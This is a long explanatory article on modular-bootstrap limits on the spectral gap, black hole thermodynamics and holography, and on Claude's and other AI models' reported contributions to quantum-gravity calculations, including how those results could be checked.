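The curve also predicted their results at c = 900 and c = 1,800, with an error of about two parts in 100,000 at the larger value. The c/9.1 figure is therefore well supported, but it is extrapolated, not proven.

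| Result | Symmetry | Limit at large c | Limit on Δ₁ at c = 1,800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hellerman | Virasoro | c/6 | 300.5 |
| Hartman and colleagues, simple form | Virasoro or U(1)^c | c/8 | 225.5 |
| Hartman and colleagues, refined form | Virasoro | c/8.503 | about 212 |
| Afkhami-Jeddi, Hartman and Tajdini | Virasoro | c/9.1 (extrapolated) | 201.0 |
| Lightest black hole, for comparison | Virasoro | c/12 | 150 |

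With U(1)^c symmetry, the best proven limit on the gap was about c/9.8. Hartman and colleagues derived it from a 1978 limit by Grigory Kabatiansky and Vladimir Levenshtein on the density of sphere packings in high dimensions. They also showed that the method could not prove a limit lower than about c/12.6 if the second function that Cohn and Elkies need always exists.

All the Virasoro limits allow a gap well above the black hole threshold, partly because black holes with Δ between c/12 and c/6 hardly affect the partition function. At β = 1 and c = 1,800, black holes with Δ = 187.5 contribute only about 10⁻¹⁰² as much as the vacuum, and at any other temperature either the vacuum or heavier black holes also outweigh them. It therefore takes very precise conditions to detect their presence.

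The spinless method also cannot rule out pure gravity. Hartman and colleagues note that its Virasoro limit can never fall below (c − 1)/12, which is almost exactly the gap that pure gravity needs. At best, the limit could have reached that value, which would have shown that no theory has a larger gap, but the extrapolation to c/9.1 suggests that it does not. Including spin might give a stronger limit, but the fast method does not work with spin because the pattern of zeros is less regular.

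Physicists nevertheless expected for years that the true limit for all CFTs was c/12, since every theory of gravity in three-dimensional AdS space has BTZ black holes. Perlmutter (2026), in *The Spectral Edge at Large Central Charge and Black Hole Statistics*, questions that reasoning, because a CFT with an unusually orderly spectrum may not be dual to ordinary gravity. For theories of free fields, the typical gap at large c is about c/17.1, while the best proven limit was still c/9.8, so the gap in an exceptional theory could be well above the typical one.

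Perlmutter's October 2026 paper lists c/8.5 and c/9.1 as the best results for Virasoro symmetry, so neither had improved in seven years. The following month, Anthropic announced that Claude had found the exact limit of the method's simplest version.

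## The exact limit Claude found for the simplest modular bootstrap

In the summary of its announcement, Anthropic says Claude found "the exact limit of the simplest version" of the technique. The summary does not give the value of the limit, or the symmetry and range of c that the result covers.

The simplest version in the physics literature is the spinless bootstrap, which uses only the condition Z(β) = Z(1/β). Afkhami-Jeddi and colleagues define it as the set of constraints on the partition function at zero angular potential. An angular potential weights states by spin, much as temperature weights them by energy, so when it is zero, a state's spin has no effect on its weight. Physicists have closely studied two such bootstraps, one assuming only Virasoro symmetry and the other U(1)^c symmetry. Their limits differ, and only the Virasoro limit applies directly to pure gravity.

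### What an exact limit requires

Most of the limits that physicists have proved are only upper bounds. A combination of conditions rules out every gap above a certain value, but a better combination might lower that value. To prove that a limit is exact, physicists must also show that no better combination exists. They usually do this by finding a list of primaries that has its gap exactly at the limit and meets every condition the method imposes, since no argument built from those conditions can exclude such a list.

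The worked bound for c = 4 can serve as an example. It used two conditions, from the first and third derivatives, and gave Δ₁ ≤ 1.081. Now take a list with the vacuum and 371.5 primaries, all at Δ = 1.081:

| Condition | Vacuum | The 371.5 primaries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First derivative | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Third derivative | 8 | −8 | 0 |

The list meets both conditions, so 1.081 is the exact limit of the two-condition method. Nobody can lower it without using more information.

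The list cannot be the spectrum of a theory, because a theory cannot contain half a primary and the sum for the fifth derivative, which should also be zero, is about 319. Once all the odd derivatives are included, the limit drops to 1, and the E8 spectrum, which belongs to a real CFT, proves that this limit is exact. At c = 12, the Leech spectrum proves in the same way that the limit of 2 is exact, although no free-field theory has that spectrum. An exact limit therefore shows how far a method can go, but does not establish whether a theory exists at the limit.

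For most other values of c, physicists had only numerical approximations. *Modular Bootstrap Revisited* (2016) could only place the slope of the best limit at large c (the number that multiplies c) between 1/12 and 1/9. The paper identified the shape of the best combination numerically, so that someone might later derive the limit exactly. It also reported a first attempt to compare the partition function at several points instead of taking derivatives at one, which gave consistent limits but was no more efficient.

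In 2019 Hartman and colleagues listed two open questions about large c. One was whether the 1978 sphere-packing bound, which gives c/9.8 for U(1)^c symmetry, is the best this kind of argument can give. The other was whether anyone could prove a Virasoro limit as low as the numerical c/9.08. A year later, Afkhami-Jeddi and colleagues wrote that no one had completely analyzed either the modular bootstrap or the corresponding sphere-packing bound, even numerically.

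### How much room the earlier bounds left

An exact limit can't be higher than a proven upper bound or lower than the gap of any list that meets all the conditions. These constraints confine it to a fairly narrow range, whichever symmetry Claude assumed.

With Virasoro symmetry, a short construction gives the lower end. Let V(β) be the contribution of the vacuum and its family to the partition function, and consider the total

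Z(β) = V(β) + V(1/β).

Exchanging β and 1/β only swaps the two terms, so the total is modular invariant in the spinless sense. The second term is equivalent to a continuous range of primaries that starts at Δ = (c − 1)/12, all with positive weights. This list meets every spinless condition, so the limit can never fall below (c − 1)/12. (An ordinary quantum theory in a box has separate energy levels, but a bootstrap argument of this kind cannot tell a continuous range from a very fine set of levels.)

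In gravity, V(β) is the contribution of AdS space without a black hole, and V(1/β) is that of the BTZ black hole. These two spacetimes therefore produce the list that rules out any lower limit.

At c = 1,800, the lower end is 149.9 and the best numerical upper bound is 201.0. The numerical results change very little as more conditions are added, so the exact value is probably close to the upper end.

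With U(1)^c symmetry, the limit at large c is at most c/9.8 and probably no lower than c/12.6. A gap in this version corresponds to a packing density, so the range can also be expressed as the factor by which the density shrinks with each added dimension:

| Gap at large c | Meaning | Density factor per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| c/9.8 | best proven limit | 0.66 |
| c/12.6 | lowest limit the method could give | 0.58 |
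| c/17.1 | typical free-field theory | 0.50 |

Compounded over 100 dimensions, the difference between the factors 0.66 and 0.58 changes the density more than 100,000-fold. The value c/12 lies inside this range but has no special importance here, because these theories are not dual to pure gravity.

### What this means for pure gravity

Since the spinless Virasoro limit can't go below (c − 1)/12, no exact value for it could rule out pure gravity. If the limit is near c/9.1, as the numerical work suggests, then at c = 1,800 the spinless conditions also permit a theory with no primary between the vacuum and Δ ≈ 200, even though BTZ black holes start at 150. Nobody has found such a theory, and the limit does not imply that one exists.

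An exact limit is still useful to someone trying to prove that pure gravity is impossible, because it shows how far the spinless method can go. Physicists lowered the proven slope from 1/6 to 1/8.5, and the numerical one to about 1/9.1, by finding better combinations of the same conditions. Once they know the best combination, any further progress has to come from facts that the spinless method leaves out.

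Spin is the obvious thing to add next. When the torus can have a twist, the sum must include an infinite family of spacetimes beyond the two terms in the construction above. Witten and Maloney found that this larger sum could not be the partition function of an ordinary quantum theory. The full conditions are therefore much harder for pure gravity to meet than the spinless condition.

It is less clear by how much the conditions on spin lower the limit on the gap. Hartman and colleagues found that they make no difference in one case at c = 4. Even with all the conditions imposed, the limit for primaries of zero spin is still 1, and a theory of eight free fermions reaches it. At c = 12, spin matters because it prevents the Leech spectrum from belonging to a free-field theory.

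### The dispute over c/12

Many physicists expected the full set of conditions to bring the limit down to c/12, because black holes start there. Perlmutter argues that this expectation rests on the unexamined assumption that reasoning about gravity applies to every CFT.

The objection has become more serious because some physicists have suggested in recent years that a smooth spacetime in three-dimensional gravity describes certain averages over CFT data, not the exact spectrum of a single CFT. A CFT with an unusually orderly spectrum could then be far from the average, and the argument from black holes would not apply to it.

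Perlmutter points out that a calculation resembling one in gravity correctly gives the typical gap of free-field theories, c/17.1, but their largest possible gap might be much higher. If Virasoro theories behave similarly, c/12 could be the typical gap rather than the maximum. This is only an analogy, and no known Virasoro theory has a gap above c/12 at large c.

An earlier paper had argued that, at large c, the lightest spin-zero primary can exceed c/12 by at most a fixed amount. Perlmutter notes that the argument works only if every primary outside the vacuum's family has zero spin. No CFT of this kind can satisfy that condition, because the Cardy formula, which gives the density of states at high energy, requires primaries with spin.

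### Adding the statistics of black holes

If the largest gap belongs to an unusually orderly CFT, we may learn little about black holes from a limit that applies to all CFTs. In *Black Holes, Random Variables and the Bootstrap*, Perlmutter (2026) therefore proposed sorting CFTs by the statistics of their energy levels. In the class he calls "normal", sums of contributions from many high-energy levels follow a bell curve. His October paper uses a related property to derive a limit on the gap.

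The property comes from random matrices. Suppose a stretch of a spectrum contains 10,000 levels on average. If the levels were independent, the actual number would typically differ from the average by about 100. The eigenvalues of a large random matrix repel one another, so their number typically differs from the average by only about one. The variance of the count grows only as the logarithm of the average, which is why Perlmutter calls the property logarithmic rigidity. Physicists expect it in black holes because the microscopic states of black holes show many signs of chaos, and the levels of chaotic quantum systems generally behave like those of random matrices.

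The derivation has four main steps:

1. Take two hypothetical CFTs with the same c and the same primaries up to (c − 1)/12, and subtract one partition function from the other. The vacuum and all the light primaries cancel, so only heavy ones remain.
2. For each remaining primary of zero spin, let δ be the amount by which its scaling dimension exceeds (c − 1)/12. Add up a/δ^(s − 1/2), where a is the difference between the numbers of such primaries in the two theories. Apart from a standard factor, this sum is an L-function, a relative of the Riemann zeta function. Modular invariance relates its value at s to its value at 1 − s.
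3. Write the same function as a product over the points where it is zero. Equating the two forms gives an equation that links the primaries to the zeros.
4. Use rigidity to control the contribution of the higher primaries, and complex analysis to control the zeros. The equation then limits the smallest δ.

The smallest δ can be isolated because its term dominates the sum when s is large. For example, if s = 10.5 and a has the same size for primaries at δ = 10 and δ = 20, the second term is about a thousandth of the first.

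Perlmutter concludes that for large enough c, the gap exceeds (c − 1)/12 by an amount that grows more slowly than c. The limit is therefore approximately c/12 at large c, the value the argument from gravity predicts. But the theorem allows one exceptional value of the gap at each c.

The exception exists because the method compares two theories. Suppose that neither has any light primaries and that their gaps are c/10 and c/11. Both gaps exceed c/12 by an amount proportional to c, so the theorem rules out this pair. It would not rule out a gap of c/10 if there were no second large gap to compare it with. If such a gap existed along a series of values of c, every other gap at those values would have to be within a multiple of (ln c)² of c/12. The multiplier is unknown, but (ln c)² itself is 56 at c = 1,800 and 191 at c = 1,000,000, where c/12 is about 83,000.

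This limit is lower than any spinless one, but it applies only if a theory's high-energy levels have the right statistics. Perlmutter deliberately leaves out the orderly theories that might have larger gaps. So he defends c/12 for theories that resemble black holes but doubts that it limits all CFTs. The limit also doesn't rule out pure gravity, because it allows a gap of c/12.

### Requiring whole numbers

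The spinless bootstrap requires only that the number of primaries at each scaling dimension isn't negative. In a real theory it must also be a whole number, as the list with 371.5 primaries shows. The effect of this requirement depends strongly on c. The same two conditions give the following lists for other theories with U(1)^c symmetry:

| c | Limit from two conditions | Primaries at the limit | Change if rounded down |
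|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.587 | 6.26 | 4% |
| 4 | 1.081 | 371.5 | 0.1% |
| 12 | 2.369 | about 1.97 million | less than 0.0001% |

Rounding 6.26 down to 6 changes the list noticeably, so the whole-number rule can exclude a lot when c is near 1. At c = 12 the change is negligible. *Modular Bootstrap Revisited* makes the same point about Virasoro symmetry. The largest permitted number of primaries at the gap grows exponentially with c, so requiring a whole number there seems to make little difference at large c.

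That argument concerns only the primaries at the gap. A real theory needs a whole number of primaries at every scaling dimension and for every spin. This is a much stronger requirement, and we learn little about its effect by rounding at one level. The standard computer methods rely on the fact that if two lists of these numbers meet the ordinary conditions, any weighted average of them does too. The whole-number requirement is difficult to use with these methods because an average of two lists of whole numbers usually contains fractions.

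### Searching for spectra directly

Physicists can also try to build a spectrum instead of excluding one. A computer starts with a trial list of light primaries, calculates how far the resulting partition function is from being modular invariant, and adjusts the list to reduce the error. Because the list is finite, physicists must estimate how much the missing heavy primaries would contribute.

Thaler and his collaborators have used machine learning for such searches at small central charge. They built candidate lists for c between 1 and 8/7, where nobody knows of an example. In a June 2026 talk, Thaler reported an "apparent" obstruction to theories with both a small central charge and a large spectral gap. If the obstruction is real, some of the gaps that the bootstrap still allows near c = 1 do not occur in any theory.

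A search of this kind gives weaker evidence than a bootstrap bound. It may fail because no spectrum exists or because the program did not find one. Any candidate it does find is only approximately modular invariant, and the full theory may still not exist. In the talk, Thaler raised several possible remedies, including calibrated confidence intervals and explicit checks with symbolic software.

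## How Claude's agents worked and how the results can be checked

### How the work was organised

In a note on Claude's methods in Anthropic's announcement, Reed says that Claude Fable 5.2 ran a small research group of copies of itself, worked out almost every piece of the black hole calculation independently, and checked its mathematics against known results. He does not give the number of copies, their roles or instructions, the running time or the cost, and he names no outside physicist who checked the work. It is also unclear what people contributed, since the remaining pieces could have come from them or from published results such as Mussel and Yacoby's two-loop formulas.

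Anthropic's *vibe physics* describes closer supervision. Its author guided Claude through a research calculation at the level of a second-year graduate student, reasoning that AI is better suited to physics problems with an established framework and a clear goal. The calculation of b fits that description, since the 2005 paper had laid out every step for gluons. It was also very long, but Claude had already done a nine-loop calculation in the same theory, as von Hippel reported in *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (2026).

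Working in a group lets two copies of Claude compute the same diagram separately and compare answers. If each is wrong one time in ten and their mistakes are independent, both are wrong only one time in a hundred. But the copies have the same training and may well make the same mistake, for instance by using the misprinted temperature formula in the 2003 paper, so agreement with results from outside the group is better evidence.

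A recent test gives a rough idea of how often models make mistakes in physics. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes how the physicist Suvrat Raju and a colleague collected problems whose solutions had never appeared online, each of which takes a leading physicist about a day. In September the best models solved about 60 per cent of them, and by the time the set was complete OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve nearly 90 per cent. At that rate, a calculation with ten such parts would be entirely right only about 35 per cent of the time if nobody checked it. Claude is a different model and the parts of its calculation may have been easier or harder than these problems, but a calculation this long needs checks.

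### What the value of b must reproduce

Reed does not say which known results Claude used. Someone judging the value of b would want to see at least the checks below, though each can miss certain mistakes.

| Check | Expected result | Mistakes it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Add up the infinite parts of the diagrams | zero | those in finite parts |
| Change the gauge | the same b | those that affect both gauges equally |
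| Change the regulator | the same b | those unrelated to the regulator, such as a miscounted diagram |
| Remove the scalars and fermions | −5.7 × 10⁻⁴ λ² | those that involve scalars or fermions |
| Keep only some of the lowest modes | the result for a simpler matrix model | those in the sums over higher modes |
| Calculate the Hagedorn temperature to first order in λ | 0.380/R × (1 + λ/8π²) | those in three-loop diagrams |

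A sign error in a diagram with an infinite part is easy to detect. Suppose one diagram grows as 0.001 × ln J, where J is the limit on angular momentum, and the others together grow as −0.001 × ln J. If the first diagram has the wrong sign, the total falls by 0.0014 each time J doubles instead of converging. That is almost as large as the coefficient Claude found, 0.00148.

Changing the gauge tests whether the diagrams have been added up correctly. Physicists often use a family of gauges labelled by a number ξ that they can choose freely. The value of b cannot depend on ξ, even though individual diagrams do. If one diagram contributes 3 + ξ and another 1 − ξ, the total is 4 for every ξ. With the wrong sign on the second diagram, the total becomes 2 + 2ξ, and its dependence on ξ reveals the mistake. Leaving out either diagram would also make the total depend on ξ.

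A second regulator needs different counterterms, so a mistake in one set would make the two regulators give different values of b. This check matters more in N=4 super Yang-Mills than in the gluon theory because the calculation must also preserve supersymmetry.

Removing the scalars and fermions also requires changing the temperature from 0.380/R to 0.759/R, the Hagedorn temperature of the gluon theory, because the published gluon value applies at that temperature. If Claude used the same gauge and cut-off as the 2005 group, a reader could also compare the gluon diagrams one by one. This would be more informative than comparing totals, where two mistakes might cancel.

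### Testing the scalars and fermions

The gluon comparison leaves most of the N=4 calculation untested. A simpler theory called the plane-wave matrix model can test some of the rest. It has no space, only a few vibrating matrices, which correspond to some of the lowest modes of N=4 super Yang-Mills on a sphere: six scalar modes, eight of the sixteen fermion modes and three of the six gluon modes. Without interactions, its transition occurs where

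6x + 8x^(3/2) + 3x² = 1.

The solution is x = 1/9, since the three terms are then 18/27, 8/27 and 1/27. The temperature is 1/ln 9, or about 0.455/R.

*The AdS/CFT Correspondence* (2007) gives the three-loop result for this model. The quartic coefficient has the same two parts as b and is negative at every temperature, so the transition is first order. Restricting every line in Claude's diagrams to the same modes should reproduce this coefficient. The calculation has so few modes that it involves no infinite sums, so a disagreement would suggest a mistake in the interactions or in the counting of diagrams.

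Supersymmetry provides a test that includes all the modes. Physicists can modify the partition function by counting fermionic states with a minus sign and weighting states by their charges, so that states related by supersymmetry cancel. The resulting quantity, the superconformal index, is the same at every coupling, so the two-loop and three-loop corrections must be zero if Claude's diagrams are adapted to calculate it. A wrong factor in a fermion diagram would usually produce a nonzero correction.

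### What the Hagedorn temperature can test

The known shift in the Hagedorn temperature T_H fixes the order-λ correction to m², the coefficient of u₁². With interactions, its value at the old temperature, 0.380/R, must be

m² = K × 0.380/R × λ/8π² ≈ 0.050λ.

The correction is 0.050λ, or 0.005 at λ = 0.1. It comes from the two-loop diagrams, which also give the number I in the formula for b. If those diagrams give a different value for the correction, the calculation has an error that arose before the three-loop work.

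The shift also shows whether two papers define λ in the same way. If one paper's λ is half as large as another's for the same interaction strength, its formula for the shift is λ/4π² instead of λ/8π², and its coefficient in b is four times as large, −5.92 × 10⁻³ instead of −1.48 × 10⁻³. The physics and the sign of the coefficient are the same.

The next order gives a much stronger test. The three-loop diagrams contain terms in u₁² as well as u₁⁴, and the u₁² terms determine the shift in T_H at order λ². Theorists already know that shift from integrability, which uses no three-loop diagrams. Claude's diagrams should give the same shift when the u₁² terms are kept instead of the u₁⁴ terms. Since both sets of terms come from the same diagrams, agreement would be good evidence that the list of diagrams, the interactions and the sums over modes are correct. A mistake in extracting the u₁⁴ terms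 is the only kind the test could easily miss.

### How an error could reverse the sign

If a diagram has the wrong sign, the total is off by twice that diagram's value. In the gluon calculation, the wrong sign on the largest contribution would have changed the three-loop total from −4.3 × 10⁻⁴ to +8.9 × 10⁻⁴, a plausible value that would have implied a continuous transition.

For N=4 super Yang-Mills, a single sign error in a contribution to b of size 0.74 × 10⁻³ λ² would account for all of Claude's value. Sign errors are particularly easy to make with fermions, because every closed fermion loop brings a factor of −1. Small numerical errors are much less of a concern, because they would have to add up to 100 per cent of b to reverse the conclusion.

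A correct value of b can be misread because papers use different sign conventions. *Phase transitions in higher derivative gravity and gauge theory* (2007) uses the weight e^S instead of e^(−S), so a positive b there means a first-order transition. It therefore describes the gluon theory's b as positive, while the 2005 group reported the same result as negative. Comparing two values of b requires checking the sign in the exponent first.

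The match with Hawking and Page's sudden transition, which Reed stresses, is little help in checking the calculation, because nothing physicists knew had ruled out a positive b. Aharony and colleagues were in a similar position with the gluon theory in 2005. Computer simulations suggested a first-order transition in a very large space, and they had found one on a small sphere. This led them to conjecture that a single line of first-order transitions connects the two, but they relied on separate tests to check their diagrams.

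### What the exact bootstrap limit must agree with

Reed reports no checks of the modular bootstrap result. The simplest check is to compare the new limit with known values. If the limit covers c = 4 and c = 12, it must equal 1 at c = 4 and 2 at c = 12, the values that the E8 and Leech spectra reach. It must also be consistent with the numerical bounds at other values of c.

Two exact cases are not enough to identify the right formula. Hartman and colleagues' simple formula, (c + 4)/8, matches both, but at c = 1,800 it is well above the best numerical limit with Virasoro symmetry. It is also not exact with U(1)^c symmetry at c = 1, where it gives 0.625 but the two conditions in the worked example already give a tighter limit of 0.587.

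If Claude's limit applies only when c is very large, the comparison has to be with the slope. A Virasoro limit should then be close to c/9.1, and a U(1)^c limit can be no higher than c/9.8. Because the 1/9.1 figure is an extrapolation, a noticeably different Virasoro slope would need an explanation but would not by itself prove a mistake.

Comparing methods is useful only when they impose the same conditions. *Finite Gauss–Sum Modular Kernels* (2025) reports a slightly stronger analytic bound on what it calls the spinless gap, but its derivation uses a twist as well as the exchange of the two circles. A bound that uses the twist can be lower than the exact limit of a method that omits it, and both can be correct. The paper also presents a theorem ruling out pure gravity in three dimensions, which no argument using only the exchange could establish.

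### Checking the proof

The proof of an exact limit has two parts, an argument that rules out larger gaps and a list of primaries that reaches the limit, and a reader can check them separately. If the list is wrong, the argument still proves an upper bound, though perhaps not the best one. If the argument is wrong, the list still proves that the limit is at least the stated value.

A known theory can help locate a mistake in the argument against larger gaps. In the worked example for c = 4, the combination contained x² − 9x + 15. If someone had written 14 instead of 15, the limit would have been 1.114 instead of 1.081, which looks just as reasonable and is also consistent with the E8 gap of 1. But when the reader puts the E8 primaries into the incorrect formula, their contributions add up to −2.91 instead of zero, so the reader knows the formula is wrong and can work back through the algebra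 to the line where 15 became 14.

Other mistakes are harder to find by trying examples. The combination must not be negative at any of the infinitely many scaling dimensions above the gap. For example, the function (y − 0.5)² − 0.01 is positive at every whole number but negative between 0.4 and 0.6, so a test at whole numbers would miss this. A proof has to cover the values between test points, usually with algebra or with computer arithmetic that tracks the largest possible rounding error. It also needs a separate argument for very large scaling dimensions.

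The amount of computation varies greatly between proofs. *Finite Gauss–Sum Modular Kernels* needs a computer only to solve one equation in one unknown, which a reader can repeat in seconds. To check a proof that relied on thousands of calculated coefficients, a reader would also need its code and data.

The strictest way to check a proof is to translate it into a language such as Lean, in which a program accepts each step only if it follows from earlier ones. On launch day, Dellinger (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Says Its New AI Model Can Solve Black Hole Mysteries* that Anthropic's new models had formalised a proof of a long-standing mathematical problem, so the company already had experience with this.

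After a machine check, physicists would still need to read the theorem's statement to confirm which symmetry it assumes, which values of c it covers and whether it allows a continuous range of primaries.

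## Where the results fit in quantum gravity research

Claude's two findings, the sign of b in N=4 super Yang-Mills and the exact limit of the simplest modular bootstrap, belong to the holographic programme. Physicists in this programme study gravity through theories that do not include it. They have answered questions that seemed hopeless before 1997, but only for universes unlike ours.

### What holography has delivered

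In string theory, physicists usually calculate a collision by adding up terms in powers of the string coupling. Chandrasekaran (2026) points out in *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone* that these terms do not determine the complete answer, even in flat space. In AdS space, the boundary CFT does determine it. The CFT has definite states and energies, so any question about gravity that physicists can translate into the CFT has a definite answer, even if nobody can calculate it yet.

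One such question is whether black holes destroy information. Hawking argued in 1976 that they do, because the radiation from an evaporating black hole seemed to carry no record of what had fallen in. Quantum mechanics forbids such a loss. A CFT is an ordinary quantum theory and never loses information, so if the duality is right, a black hole in AdS space doesn't either. The duality alone does not answer the harder question of how the information gets out.

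The programme has also connected geometry with entanglement, the quantum correlation between separate parts of a system. In 2006 Shinsei Ryu and Tadashi Takayanagi proposed a formula for the entropy that one part of the boundary has because of its entanglement with the rest. In their formula, this entropy equals the area of the smallest surface in the interior that ends on the edge of that part, divided by 4G.

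In three dimensions this "surface" is a line through curved space. For c = 1,800 the AdS radius L is 1,200 Planck lengths. Doubling a short stretch of the boundary lengthens the line by 2L ln 2, or 1,664 Planck lengths, and a quarter of that is 416. The CFT formula, which counts correlations in a theory without gravity, gives the same increase in entropy, (c/3) ln 2 = 416.

Physicists later discovered how the boundary stores the interior. If someone divides the boundary circle into three equal arcs, any two arcs contain enough information to describe a measurement at the centre of the space, but a single arc does not. Computer engineers use error-correcting codes with the same property, so that data survive if one of three discs fails.

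### Why our universe lies outside the programme

All of this relies on the boundary of AdS space, and our universe has no such boundary. Light sent outwards in AdS space comes back. Our universe has a positive cosmological constant, and light that leaves Earth today will never reach a galaxy now more than about 17 billion light-years away, because the space in between expands too fast.

In the far future our universe should approach de Sitter space, the positively curved counterpart of AdS space. De Sitter space has boundaries only in the infinite past and future. A theory on one of these boundaries would have no time direction of its own, so it is unclear what energy or temperature would mean in it. Physicists have suggested several versions of holography for de Sitter space, but none is as precise or as well tested as AdS/CFT.

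The entropy of de Sitter space also suggests a different kind of theory from a CFT. An observer there is surrounded by a horizon, whose entropy is a quarter of its area in Planck units, or about 3 × 10¹²² for our universe. Many physicists read this as a limit on the number of states the observer's region can have, whereas a CFT has infinitely many.

Work on AdS space can still be relevant to real black holes. If our universe had a negative cosmological constant with an AdS radius of 17 billion light-years, the term r²/L² would be less than 10⁻⁴⁵ at the horizon of a black hole with the Sun's mass. Its effect would be too small to detect near the hole, so what physicists learn about small black holes in AdS space may well be true of real ones. This argument does not apply to the Hawking-Page transition, which involves black holes about as large as the AdS radius.

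### String theory, its critics and its rivals

N=4 super Yang-Mills is dual to a string theory, so Claude's first result is also a result about strings. *Are Strings Still Our Best Hope for a Theory of Everything?* (Wolchover, 2026) describes string theory as still the most popular candidate for a single theory of all matter and forces, 58 years after it first appeared.

Defenders of string theory can point out that physicists don't have to add gravity to it, because one of the vibrations of a closed string has exactly the properties of a graviton, the quantum particle of gravity. Strings also split and join over a small region instead of at a point, which removes the infinities that appear when physicists treat gravitons as points.

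The theory also passed a hard test in 1996, when Andrew Strominger and Cumrun Vafa used it to count the microscopic states of certain highly charged black holes. The count gave the same entropy as the one calculated from the horizon's area. In a standard version with three whole-number charges, both methods give 2π times the square root of the charges' product, or about 6,283 when each charge is 100. These black holes have an unusual amount of symmetry, and nobody has done an equally exact count for the kind of black hole astronomers observe.

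Critics mostly object that string theory makes no prediction anyone can check. Strings and the extra dimensions it requires would show up at scales of about 10⁻³³ centimetres, far smaller than any planned experiment can resolve. For this reason the mathematical physicist Peter Woit calls the theory "not even wrong". Sabine Hossenfelder, a former physicist, has compared it to a zombie. String theory also seems to have an enormous number of solutions, each with its own particles and forces, and physicists have not found one that matches our universe in detail.

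Claude's results don't affect this argument. A negative b is evidence that one string theory behaves sensibly when its strings are long, but it has no bearing on whether nature contains strings. The defenders' better reply is that holography is useful even if string theory doesn't describe nature, because the gauge theory on the boundary exists as mathematics either way.

The main alternatives start from other ideas:

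- Loop quantum gravity treats the geometry of space itself as the thing to quantise, though its researchers have yet to show in general that Einstein's equations emerge at large scales.
- Physicists who work on asymptotic safety suspect that the infinitely many unknown constants of quantised gravity are related, so that a few measurements would fix them all.
- In causal dynamical triangulations, a computer builds spacetimes from tiny identical blocks and averages over the ways of fitting them together.
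- Causal set theory replaces spacetime with a collection of separate events and a list of which ones can affect which.
- The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim's postquantum theory keeps gravity classical and adds randomness to it.

### GPT-5.2 Pro and the graviton amplitudes

AI models had contributed to this field before November. In March 2026 five physicists, two of them affiliated with OpenAI, published a result they had found with the company's model GPT-5.2 Pro. The result concerns scattering amplitudes, which physicists use to calculate how likely particles are to interact in a given way.

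Physicists label a graviton plus if its spin points along its motion and minus if it points against it. Textbook arguments imply that if exactly one graviton is minus and the rest are plus, the amplitude is zero at tree level, the simplest approximation, in which the diagrams have no loops. OpenAI's *Extending single-minus amplitudes to gravitons* (2026) explains that these arguments assume the particles move in generic directions. The amplitude is not zero when their momenta line up in a special way.

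The group had already shown this for gluons. They gave GPT-5.2 Pro the gluon paper and asked it to construct the corresponding amplitudes for gravity. The model solved the problem and wrote a first draft of the gravity paper. It used the directed matrix-tree theorem, which turns a sum over all the ways to connect a set of points without loops into one determinant. Ten points can be connected in 100 million such ways, but the sum over them equals the determinant of a 9 × 9 grid of numbers.

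The physicists then verified the formulas analytically and checked them against known limits. According to OpenAI, checking and writing took up much of the time between the two papers. The company calls the result a small step towards quantum gravity, which is fair because the infinities that make gravity hard to quantise come from loops, and tree-level amplitudes have no loops. The new amplitudes' infinite-dimensional symmetry is more promising, since many physicists expect it to matter in a full theory.

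### Claude's nine-loop amplitude

The second case began in August 2026, when Matt von Hippel, a science writer and former theoretical physicist, challenged AI companies to solve an open problem in his old field at a price an ordinary academic could pay. He wanted a problem that was hard to compute, because nobody can tell how hard an idea is to find until someone has found it.

One problem on von Hippel's list was the nine-loop amplitude for six particles in N=4 super Yang-Mills at large N. The physicist Lance Dixon and his collaborators had advanced from three loops in 2011 to eight in 2023. 新智元's *Claude刷新物理学世界纪录！单挑基于杨振宁理论9圈难题* (2026) notes that von Hippel was an author of the papers on five, six and seven loops.

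Dixon's group reached nine loops without evaluating the diagrams. They write down the most general answer that could be right, with unknown coefficients, and then impose conditions until only one possibility remains. For example, suppose that an answer must have the form p + qx + rx², be zero at x = 0, stay the same when x becomes 1 − x, and equal 1 at x = 1/2. The only function that meets these conditions is 4x(1 − x). No such shortcut is known for b, although b requires only three loops.

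Two physicists at Anthropic gave the problem to Claude Fable 5.1 in a single prompt, and afterwards asked only for a progress report every few hours. Claude worked for several days and did the calculation by two independent routes, which agreed on more than 100,000 nonzero coefficients. Each route cost about $1,000 to $2,000, according to *仅用数天时间，大模型Claude完成散射振幅九圈计算* (2026) in the Chinese newspaper 科技日报. Dixon verified the result independently.

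Von Hippel was impressed more by the price than by the physics. In *It Got to My Field* (2026), a post on his blog 4 gravitons, he explains that there was already a clear recipe for solving the problem, worked out over several papers, and that another group got most of the result at about the same time with much less help from AI. He had wrongly expected the problem to need so much computing power that only a new technique would work. More than 90 per cent of the computing cost went on running the language model rather than on the calculation.

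Anthropic paid von Hippel to write about the result, though he had agreed only to light edits. He judged the company's story plausible but had not seen the model's logs. Dixon's check is stronger evidence because it does not depend on how the answer was produced.

### Chandrasekaran's proposal

A third project was far more ambitious. On 25 November 2026, eight days after Anthropic's announcement, Venkatesa Chandrasekaran of Stanford University posted a paper proposing a complete quantisation of gravity in four dimensions. He credits GPT-6 Astra with helping to develop several calculations and proofs over many months, using about 400 million tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). The paper does not identify which steps came from the model. Chandrasekaran also works at OpenAI, according to Faisal (2026) in *GPT-6 Astra Helped Write a Quantum Gravity Theory*.

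Chandrasekaran's proposal starts with a causal diamond, the region that an observer can both send signals to and receive signals from between two moments. The diamond is enclosed by two null cones, the surfaces that flashes of light trace out in spacetime. If the moments are one second apart in flat space, the cones meet in a sphere with a radius of half a light-second. The proposal has no boundary at infinity and no dual theory.

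The construction then has four main steps:

1. Solve the part of Einstein's equations that restricts the starting data. On a null cone this is much easier than on an ordinary slice of space, because the conditions apply along each light ray separately.
2. Turn the remaining free data into quantum operators.
3. Build a space of quantum states on which these operators act.
4. Join neighbouring diamonds by summing over every state on the boundary they share.

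In *Quantum geometry of the null cone*, Wieland (2024) had already quantised data on a null cone without assuming weak gravity, so the new claims are about the steps after this one. Chandrasekaran reports that each sum in the last step is finite. As a test, he calculates the amplitude for two gravitons to appear and disappear on a null cone, and gets a finite answer where the usual expansion in powers of G gives an infinite one.

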